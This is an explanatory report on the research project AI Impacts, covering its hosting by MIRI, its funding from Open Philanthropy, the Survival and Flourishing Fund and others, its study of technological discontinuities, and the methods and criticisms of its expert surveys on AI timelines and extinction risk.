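# AI Impacts and its ties to MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and later AI forecasting groups

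## What AI Impacts is and how MIRI hosts it

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced AI will arrive and what will happen when it does. Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy and economics, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started it in 2014. It is best known for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace has run the survey four times since 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, hosts the project, which is not a separate legal entity. One of its main funders has been Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, worked with AI Impacts on the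 first survey. Because AI Impacts aims to tell other people what to expect from AI, it matters how independent its conclusions are.

On its About page, AI Impacts calls public discussion of long-run AI questions "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". In response, it gathers the available evidence, lays out the arguments and tries to reach a reasonable view. Grace and Christiano wanted to know when AI would match human abilities, how fast progress would be around that point, and how much warning people would get. Their intended readers were AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers.

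AI Impacts mostly publishes reference pages, now kept on a wiki, which staff revise as they learn more. It also has a blog and publishes occasional reports. In a year-end update, Stewart and Grace (2022) listed work as varied as a database of inducement prizes, a review of the mental abilities of honeybees and a case study, then in progress, of Alexander Fleming's attempts to warn the world about antibiotic resistance.

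That update came at the project's high point. During 2022 it had grown from two full-time staff to seven, chosen from more than 250 applicants, and had hosted six summer interns. By November 2026 the About page listed one researcher, Grace, and two support staff, Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema. Five of the 2022 staff and Christiano are now on a list of 18 past contributors. The AI Impacts blog had one post in 2025, an October piece by Grace defending the survey's methods, which was still the newest post in April 2026.

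### Origins

According to AI Impacts, the project began with Grace and Christiano trying out a way to rank philanthropic causes using structured arguments. When they reached the risks from AI, they found that hardly anyone had researched or documented the considerations, although many decisions, including their own, depended on them. So they dropped the other causes. They also replaced the rigid argument format, which had proved fragile, with a looser web of linked pages.

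MIRI had close ties to AI Impacts from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, told supporters about the new website in *MIRI's September newsletter* (2014). Four months later, in *An improved "AI Impacts" website* (2015), MIRI reported that a donor had given it money specifically to improve the site. MIRI staff had moved the old content to a sturdier platform and had also worked on the content with the two founders. In the same notice, MIRI called Christiano a "frequent MIRI collaborator" and Grace a "part-time MIRI researcher".

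Two days before that notice, Grace had opened the project's blog. In her first post, *The AI Impacts Blog* (2015), she named Christiano and herself as the project's authors. She based the work on the premises that the details of AI's arrival matter, since seven years to prepare is very different from seventy, and that available data can improve people's guesses about those details. She proposed breaking large questions into smaller ones until they became answerable. For example, asking whether AI will leap past human level leads to asking when technologies leap, and then to asking why explosives leapt with the atomic bomb.

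For a couple of years, AI Impacts was hard to distinguish from MIRI. In spring 2015 AI Impacts was analysing a dataset of individual AI predictions that MIRI had collected. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, recommended $49,310 for the project. Its profile of the grant, Kumar's *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (2016), lists Grace as a research associate at MIRI. A 2016 MIRI newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, included an AI Impacts article among MIRI's research updates.

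### What happens to a donation

The legal arrangement between the two is fiscal sponsorship. A project without a legal identity borrows that of a registered charity, which receives money on its behalf and keeps its books. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by an employee of one provider of such services, compares it to building a house with the framework already in place. ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement to do good by evidence and calculation, to which AI Impacts also belongs.)

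On its donation page, AI Impacts asks donors to make cheques payable to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), post them to MIRI's San Francisco address and write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI knows where to direct the money. Online gifts made through the page are marked for AI Impacts automatically. AI Impacts promises a tax receipt without specifying who issues it, but MIRI is the charity that receives the cheque, so any tax deduction depends on MIRI's charitable status.

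The $1,000 then enters MIRI's accounts as money "with donor restrictions", which MIRI may spend only for the purpose the donor named. AI Impacts has its own line in those accounts. When the project spends the money, say on a researcher's pay, MIRI releases it from restriction and records it as its own expense. MIRI handles larger grants the same way, which is why Open Philanthropy described its support as going to AI Impacts "via" MIRI.

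The balance on that line fell from $489,315 at the end of 2022 to $416,870 a year later, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). It fell to $166,395 by the end of 2024 and, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, to $2,399 by the end of 2025.

MIRI does not publish what AI Impacts spends, but subtraction gives a close estimate. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows that MIRI took in $310,550 of restricted money in 2024 and released $3,066,425. Of the money released, $2,500,000 came from a large sum that donors had tied to particular years, and $5,400 came from a small fund for retraining people in AI safety. If all the new restricted money was for AI Impacts, which seems likely, the project drew the remaining $561,025 that year, a little under a tenth of MIRI's total expenses. For 2025, the same calculation gives only a range,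 roughly $164,000 to $325,000, because a second research project shared the restricted category.

These figures could be too low. MIRI's accounting policy lets it book a restricted gift as unrestricted if the restriction ends within the year, so money that AI Impacts received and spent in the same year might never appear in the fund. On 22 December 2022, Stewart and Grace wrote that the project had around $662,000, but the fund held only $489,315 nine days later. Perhaps a promised grant had not arrived, or MIRI had recorded some of the project's money elsewhere. A nearly empty fund at the end of 2025 fits a project with one researcher, but it doesn't prove that AI Impacts had run out of money.

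Some projects leave such an arrangement quickly. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent most of 2022 under another charity and incorporated on its own that October, according to its disclosure page *We are committed to transparency*. AI Impacts was still included in another organization's accounts more than a decade after its founding.

### Host, funder, director

AI Impacts is "at MIRI" in the sense that MIRI is its fiscal sponsor. This doesn't imply that MIRI pays for the project or tells it what to find. The government treats a sponsor and its project as one entity, and the two share their accounting, but the project typically raises its own money and directs its own work. The documents make it possible to check whether AI Impacts follows this pattern.

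AI Impacts' money comes mostly from its own donors rather than from MIRI. A restricted fund holds what donors gave specifically for AI Impacts, as opposed to money MIRI chose to allot to it. The donation page acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a channel for the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn) and several past supporters, but not MIRI. MIRI has helped in other ways. It employed Grace part-time in the early days, though it is unclear whether that pay covered her work on AI Impacts. It also rebuilt the website with a donor's money. Rintjema, one of the two support staff at AI Impacts, is also MIRI's chief financial officer and has worked at MIRI since 2015. The accounts don't show whether MIRI charges the project for any of this help.

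It is harder to tell whether MIRI directs AI Impacts, because influence need not leave a written record. Formally, the project runs itself. In 2022, Stewart and Grace wrote that Rick Korzekwa had just become director and was in charge of decisions about running the organization, while Grace oversaw research and kept a veto. They described no role for MIRI. In late 2024, MIRI's team page listed Grace among the research staff but called AI Impacts "an independent research project". MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes two programmes, technical work on AI governance and public outreach, which account for all the programme spending in the return. The costs of AI Impacts must therefore fall within them, but neither description mentions the project. If MIRI had considered the survey its own work, it would probably have said so there.

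Still, a sponsor is legally responsible for how its projects use charitable money, and MIRI's board could presumably refuse to pay for something. There is no known case of it doing so.

Few people have moved between AI Impacts and MIRI, although the two share an address. Harlan Stewart is the only person who clearly moved from AI Impacts to MIRI. He joined AI Impacts as a research assistant in 2022, co-authored one of its surveys, and went to MIRI in 2024, where he became head of outreach, according to his MIRI profile. Grace had earlier moved the other way, from part-time work at MIRI to AI Impacts, which she still leads. Rintjema works for both.

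### The study of sudden leaps

In February 2015 AI Impacts began the *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a search through the history of technology for sudden jumps, meant to show how likely AI is to make one. MIRI had a strong opinion on this question, so the research is a better test of AI Impacts' independence than any organization chart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has long expected AI to arrive abruptly. A hostile critic commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* described his old picture as a self-improving program written by a small group, "brain in a box in a basement" style. But Yudkowsky has himself defended the idea of a sharp break, including in later debates with Christiano. Christiano expects very fast but continuous change, in which weaker systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones appear. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagreed about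 what the study set out to measure.

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collected the record values over time. They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past progress. When a new record beat the trend, they measured the size of the discontinuity as the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach that record. They called the jump "robust" if, in Grace's judgment, the new record lay clearly outside any plausible reading of the earlier trend.

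In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace reported results for 37 trends. Ten events were robust jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and five more were robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but in series so irregular that it was unclear whether they were remarkable. Grace warned that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the methods involved many judgments, but she expected the broad outlines to hold.

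Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump in progress. An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT match the power of one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that rating rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about every five centuries. In 1945 it jumped to around 4,500, about eleven more doublings, or roughly 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace listed features that might explain the jump: a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material, an enormous budget, and the fact that scientists recognized the possibility only when it was already well worth pursuing on a huge scale.

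In other cases, the size of the jump depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, according to *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

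Whether progress counts as "continuous", in AI as elsewhere, also depends on the curve used to extrapolate from the past. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's ships, used as a proxy because data on the largest ships was missing, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

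Steady progress can produce a sudden jump when a technology crosses a threshold, and this mechanism seems especially relevant to the dispute. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace found the same pattern in intercontinental missiles, and pointed out that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

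This evidence doesn't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Ten jumps of more than a century's progress are enough to refute the claim that technology never leaps, but they don't give a base rate, because the researchers looked for leaps instead of sampling trends at random. The atomic bomb is the best precedent for a sharp break, but it came from the Manhattan Project, which cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, not from a small group. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can still answer that gradual progress on a measure can have sudden consequences. Early cars were poor for years and had little effect, and then they became good enough to replace horses.

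The study doesn't clearly support either man, which suggests that AI Impacts didn't take its conclusions from MIRI. Its tie to MIRI does show in the choice of subject. People around MIRI were debating whether AI would advance in a sudden leap, and two of the first posts AI Impacts published, in January 2015, were about nuclear weapons and the biggest technological leaps.

AI Impacts has also published the views of people who are less worried than MIRI. In 2019, as part of what AI Impacts called an AI optimism project, Asya Bergal, then on its staff, interviewed Christiano about why he was "relatively hopeful" that the arrival of advanced AI would go well. AI Impacts published a transcript and a summary. Christiano was by then on OpenAI's safety team, but he was not an outsider, since he had co-founded AI Impacts.

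In 2022 Grace published both a list of counterarguments to the basic case that AI threatens human existence and an argument that efforts to slow AI down deserve more serious consideration. In 2023 MIRI turned to campaigning for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. Grace's second piece had already taken a similar position, but there is no evidence that it prompted MIRI's change.

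## Open Philanthropy as funder and user of the research

Open Philanthropy has been one of AI Impacts' two largest funders. Between 2016 and 2023 it recommended six grants to the project, totaling $1,511,893. Over the same years, its own staff drew on AI Impacts' work to study when advanced AI would arrive. A funder that uses research it pays for may treat that research as an outside opinion.

### The six grants

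| Date | Amount | Purpose | Named investigator | Through MIRI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support | None | Not stated |
| June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support | Daniel Dewey | Yes |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support | Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra | Yes |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support | None | Not stated |
| August 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey | None | Not stated |
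| 2023 | $620,000 over two years | General support | None | Not stated |

An investigator is the staff member who looks into a possible grant. The date of the survey grant comes from Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Where the table has "not stated", the money probably went through MIRI, since AI Impacts has no separate legal identity.

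The last three grants make up about 88% of the total. From December 2016 until the spring of 2022, Open Philanthropy's support averaged about $33,000 a year, hardly enough to employ one researcher in Berkeley. In June 2022 it made a grant, *AI Impacts — General Support*, that was twice the size of all the earlier ones together.

Five of the six grants, accounting for 77% of the money, were for general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Only the survey grant paid for a particular piece of research. Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about its reasons. In 2018 it called its grant "discretionary" and a renewal, and wrote that AI Impacts would work on "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. Its notices for the other grants are just as short.

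There is no sign of a later grant under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to AI Impacts showed none after 2023. In April 2026, Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, also showed none after 2023.

MIRI's accounts show $310,550 of restricted income in 2024, of which $310,000 may have been half of Open Philanthropy's two-year, $620,000 grant from 2023. The accounts don't list donors, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, that instalment supplied nearly all the new money in AI Impacts' fund that year, and a little over half of what the project seems to have spent. The fund was nearly empty by the end of 2025, when the grant would have run out.

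### What the same funder gave MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave far more to MIRI than to AI Impacts, despite its published doubts about MIRI's research. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 and explained why it had not given more. As it recalled a year later, it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was worth more than others and had trouble judging the technical quality of the results. It also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field.

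In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3,750,000 over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It changed its mind largely because of one very positive review, by a machine learning researcher it trusted, of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a big one to MIRI would stand out less. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

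The gap between Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI and for AI Impacts was widest in 2020, when it recommended $7,703,750 for MIRI and AI Impacts received $50,000. A committee set the MIRI amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy also once gave $150,000, three times AI Impacts' 2020 grant, to a MIRI project to retrain programmers for AI safety work.

The doubts were about MIRI's technical research, which AI Impacts doesn't do, so they are little evidence of the quality of AI Impacts' forecasting. Open Philanthropy judged the two separately. In the same year that it limited MIRI to $500,000, it made a separate grant to AI Impacts rather than leaving MIRI to decide whether to fund the project. The size of that grant suggests that AI Impacts was a minor interest. When Open Philanthropy later spent heavily on the study of AI trends, most of the money went elsewhere. A single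 grant to the research group Epoch, for $6,922,565, was more than four times everything it ever gave AI Impacts.

### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been a second large source of money for AI Impacts. It has recommended $1,671,000 for the group, slightly more than Open Philanthropy, and names MIRI as the receiving charity every time.

| SFF round | Amount | Source |
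|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $70,000 | SFF's own account |
| Early 2020 | $60,000 | Jaan Tallinn $40,000, Jed McCaleb $20,000 |
| Early 2021 | $303,000 | Tallinn $221,000, McCaleb $82,000 |
| Late 2022 | $546,000 | Tallinn |
| Late 2023 | $341,000 | Tallinn $179,000, Future of Life Institute $162,000 |
| 2026 | $351,000 | Moskovitz $239,000, Tallinn $112,000 |

SFF works differently from Open Philanthropy. A changing group of independent assessors studies the applications and recommends amounts, and wealthy donors then pay. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", says the donors' priorities guide the assessors but don't bind them. Tallinn has paid for most of the grants to AI Impacts, but he did not necessarily choose it himself. McCaleb, like many donors in this field, made his money in cryptocurrency.

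AI Impacts also received smaller sums from several other funders. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, it had received $250,000 from the Future Fund and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and regrants them. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its grant was probably the $250,000 that Longterm Wiki lists for June 2022, for a rerun of the 2016 survey. If so, the Future Fund paid for the second survey and Open Philanthropy supported the third.

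The Future of Life Institute also gave AI Impacts an early grant of $49,310. AI Impacts thanks FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the company Fathom Computing for past support, without giving amounts.

The amounts on record come to about $3.56 million, of which Open Philanthropy accounts for 43% and SFF for 47%. These shares are rough because they leave out private donors and the three supporters just mentioned, and because recommended grants aren't always paid in full. Still, they make it hard to describe AI Impacts as controlled by Open Philanthropy. Before 2022, SFF had recommended more than twice as much for it as Open Philanthropy had.

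In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $965,000, nearly three times SFF's contribution. AI Impacts had a bigger payroll by then, after the 2022 hiring that Stewart and Grace had reported. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Future Fund had together committed about $1.16 million in 2022. SFF recommended nothing for AI Impacts in 2024 or 2025, and there is no record of a new Open Philanthropy grant. The loss of funding is an obvious explanation for the later fall in staff, but neither funder has published a reason for stopping, and AI Impacts may have chosen to shrink for other reasons.

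Moskovitz and Tuna launched the organization that became Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of what it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Moskovitz's $239,000 in the 2026 grant therefore came from the same fortune as the Open Philanthropy grants, but through SFF's assessors. MIRI, AI Impacts' host, also reported a $10 million gift from him in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), over six times what Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts in total.

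The funding looks much less varied when grouped by whose money it was instead of by which organization gave it. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune and Tallinn's together account for about four-fifths of the recorded total. Nearly all the remaining funders also belong to effective altruism or to the campaign against AI risk. AI Impacts could perhaps survive losing any one of these funders, but it would be in more trouble if they all lost interest.

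### What Open Philanthropy did with the research

Open Philanthropy needed forecasts of AI because it had to decide how much to spend on AI risk, and how soon. It had several staff members write long reports on AI forecasting. Two of those staff members, Cotra and Davidson, were the investigators for the 2020 grant to AI Impacts.

The clearest borrowing is in a 2020 report by their colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the answer in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does in a second. One, which he called the communication method, starts from how much information the brain moves around, and for this he used an estimate that AI Impacts had published in 2015.

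AI Impacts had borrowed a benchmark for supercomputers, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a large network. In the brain, the links are synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts assumed the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals a second. Multiplying the low figures gives 1.8 × 10¹³ TEPS, and multiplying the high ones gives 6.4 × 10¹⁴.

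To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at computers with known scores on both measures. These computers performed a little under two traversals for every thousand arithmetic operations. If the brain has the same balance between communication and calculation, its traversals correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That assumption is very uncertain, because different pressures shaped that balance in engineering and in evolution.

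Carlsmith gave the method little weight. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does. The AI Impacts range is 10 to 300 times higher, although the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

The difference matters because Cotra used Carlsmith's work on the brain in her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She estimated from it how large an AI system would have to be, then asked when somebody could afford to train it. A higher figure for the brain means a larger system and a more expensive training run, so her forecast would have given a later date if Carlsmith had adopted the AI Impacts range as his main estimate. In 2023, Davidson extended Cotra's framework to ask how fast AI would improve as it approached and passed human level, a question close to the one behind AI Impacts' discontinuity study.

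In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave the 2016 survey of AI researchers a more prominent place in his summary of the evidence on AI timelines for general readers. He presented it alongside Cotra's forecast and an earlier report by Davidson as one of several separate approaches to the question.

Asya Bergal later left AI Impacts and joined Open Philanthropy as a grantmaker, and Luke Muehlhauser had gone there from MIRI in 2015. Such moves are common in a small field, and there is no evidence that either of them decided a grant to AI Impacts. But Open Philanthropy named no investigator for its three largest grants to AI Impacts, so outsiders can't check who decided them.

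### Did the money shape the evidence?

A funder's money can bias research without anyone applying pressure. The funder may choose people who already share its views, and those people know who will decide on the next grant. If the funder then counts their findings as independent support for its own forecasts, it is partly counting its own opinion twice. This would matter most for Karnofsky's summary, which was persuasive because different methods pointed to similar conclusions.

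AI Impacts published its estimate of the brain's computing power in 2015 and ran its first survey in mid-2016. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the group in December 2016, so the grant can't have shaped either result, although the hope of future money might have. The brain estimate also implied later AI than Carlsmith's preferred figure did, and one would expect a group trying to please a funder worried about AI to err in the other direction.

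A simpler account of the grants is also possible: Open Philanthropy was buying research it needed and could hardly get elsewhere. When AI Impacts opened a donations page, Grace (2015) argued that forecasting was a neglected part of preparing for AI and that cheap projects could improve it. Open Philanthropy seems to have agreed that forecasting was neglected, since it had its own staff work on the subject for years. This account would also explain why Cotra and Davidson investigated the 2020 grant, because they knew the field and could tell whether the work was useful. People who might use the research therefore helped decide whether to fund it, but the grant was small and came with no assigned topic.

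The argument from scarcity is weaker for the 2022 and 2023 grants, because by then Epoch was also studying AI trends with Open Philanthropy's support. The survey grant deserves the most suspicion because it was the only one that paid for a particular result that Open Philanthropy could expect to use. But Open Philanthropy had limited room to influence that result, since AI Impacts was repeating a survey whose main questions dated from 2016, and the answers came from thousands of researchers with no stake in the grant. The money could still affect whether AI Impacts repeated the survey so soon, and on what scale.

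The influence of a shared outlook is harder to rule out than interference by AI Impacts' funders. Almost all of them think advanced AI may be extremely dangerous, and if AI Impacts kept concluding otherwise, it might struggle to replace them. It has tested this only a little, with its AI optimism project and Grace's 2022 counterarguments. Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to AI Impacts the year after the counterarguments appeared.

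## FHI researchers and the survey of AI experts

The survey that Open Philanthropy supported in 2023 began in 2016 as joint work with researchers at FHI, the Oxford centre, which had already run a survey of its own. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports on a short questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom, both then at FHI, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when the experts expected "high-level machine intelligence", what risks they saw in it, and how soon superintelligence would follow. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

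### The 2016 round

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported the first round of ESPAI. Katja Grace listed both FHI and AI Impacts as her affiliations, so she was on both sides of the partnership. Her coauthors were John Salvatier of AI Impacts, Owain Evans of FHI, Baobao Zhang of Yale University's political science department, and Allan Dafoe of both FHI and Yale.

The survey took its central term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from FHI's older survey, in which Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace and her co-authors instead required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They pointed out that a stricter definition should, other things being equal, produce later dates. AI Impacts had published a page about the earlier polls in January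 2015.

The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. Between May and June 2016, 352 of them answered, or 21%. Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half the time these were the years by which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. Otherwise they were the chances they would give it after 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is person i's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, the group's forecast is

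F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. In 2016 that was 45 years away, in 2061.

Some respondents instead answered a question about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Logically this is nearly the same as HLMI, yet their forecast did not reach a 50% chance for 122 years. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

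The respondents also divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Most later arguments about the survey have been about that 5%.

### The partnership after 2016

FHI was formally involved in the survey for only a short time. Zhang led a separate survey of machine learning researchers in 2019. The resulting paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), cites several AI Impacts pages. Grace repeated the original survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023.

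By the time *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported the 2023 survey results, none of its seven authors listed FHI as an affiliation. Four were at AI Impacts, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler was a psychologist at the University of Bonn, and Ben Weinstein-Raun was independent. Jan Brauner, one of the senior authors, was in Oxford's computer science department, so Oxford still had a real part in the paper, though not through FHI.

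The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 round. It covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds and has two additional authors, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts and Salvatier, who was by then independent. Only Grace and Salvatier are named on both this paper and the 2017 one.

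For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the past year at six leading venues, up from two. They offered $50 for a completed survey, and 2,778 people took part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in earlier rounds, so the results can be compared.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Median chance of "extremely bad" outcome |
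|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

(In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* the HLMI date was 2059. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved it to 2060.)

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in just over a year, during which ChatGPT was released. The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that people from the four new venues held similar opinions to people from the original two.

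The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than those 13 years. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who named probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure combines both groups' answers. The 2022 survey used the same mix and its combined answer was 37 years, so even the 2023 group with the later estimate expected HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample had. The shift therefore looks real, although the date itself is uncertain.

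By August 2026, AI Impacts was featuring its 2024 survey on its website under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, because its 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. Grace still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, so the answers were at least ten months old when they were published. The response rate may also have dropped. Grace has said that "tens of thousands" of people were contacted in 2024, and 1,580 answers to even 20,000 invitations would be about 8%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

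### Objections to the extinction questions

In January 2024 many newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected complaints from people who had received the questionnaire.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. The question about HLMI's long-run effects did require this. But Grace's team also asked, without that assumption, how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Someone who thought HLMI impossible could have answered zero.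 The median answer was again 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He called the questions "baseless speculation" because they didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. One version did name a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, but the answers to it lend some support to his criticism. The median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing the same outcome by any route, even though loss of control is only one of those routes and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Each version went to different people, chosen at random, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, the respondents as a group can't have been working from a careful model of the risk, and Dietterich doubted that most of them were.

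In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which she wrote in October 2025, Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She still defends the survey, partly because it disproves the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

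A related worry is that people who aren't used to probabilities write "5%" when they mean something tiny. Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that someone with a minuscule number in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as rounding. She also knows of no other study with the same result. Her reply explains the spread of answers quite well, but the size of the change in Karger's study is still a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

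*What are AI researchers worried about?*, a March 2026 paper, reported that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. In the 2023 round, more than half the respondents thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. She also concedes that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, since many respondents may have had other disasters in mind. The survey is therefore good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the risk, but not that it preoccupies them.

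### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and the other 85% could think differently. After Grace (2024) summarized the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. She also noticed that the six venues the survey drew from included none of the conferences devoted to AI and ethics.

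AI Impacts replies that few people could have chosen to take part because of the extinction questions, since the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It adds that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also compares its response rate with that of another recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%.

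AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the survey's headline number, a median 5% chance of extinction or similar, because it stays the same without them. The best check is a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, and the median was still 5% among those who had thought about it a little or very little.

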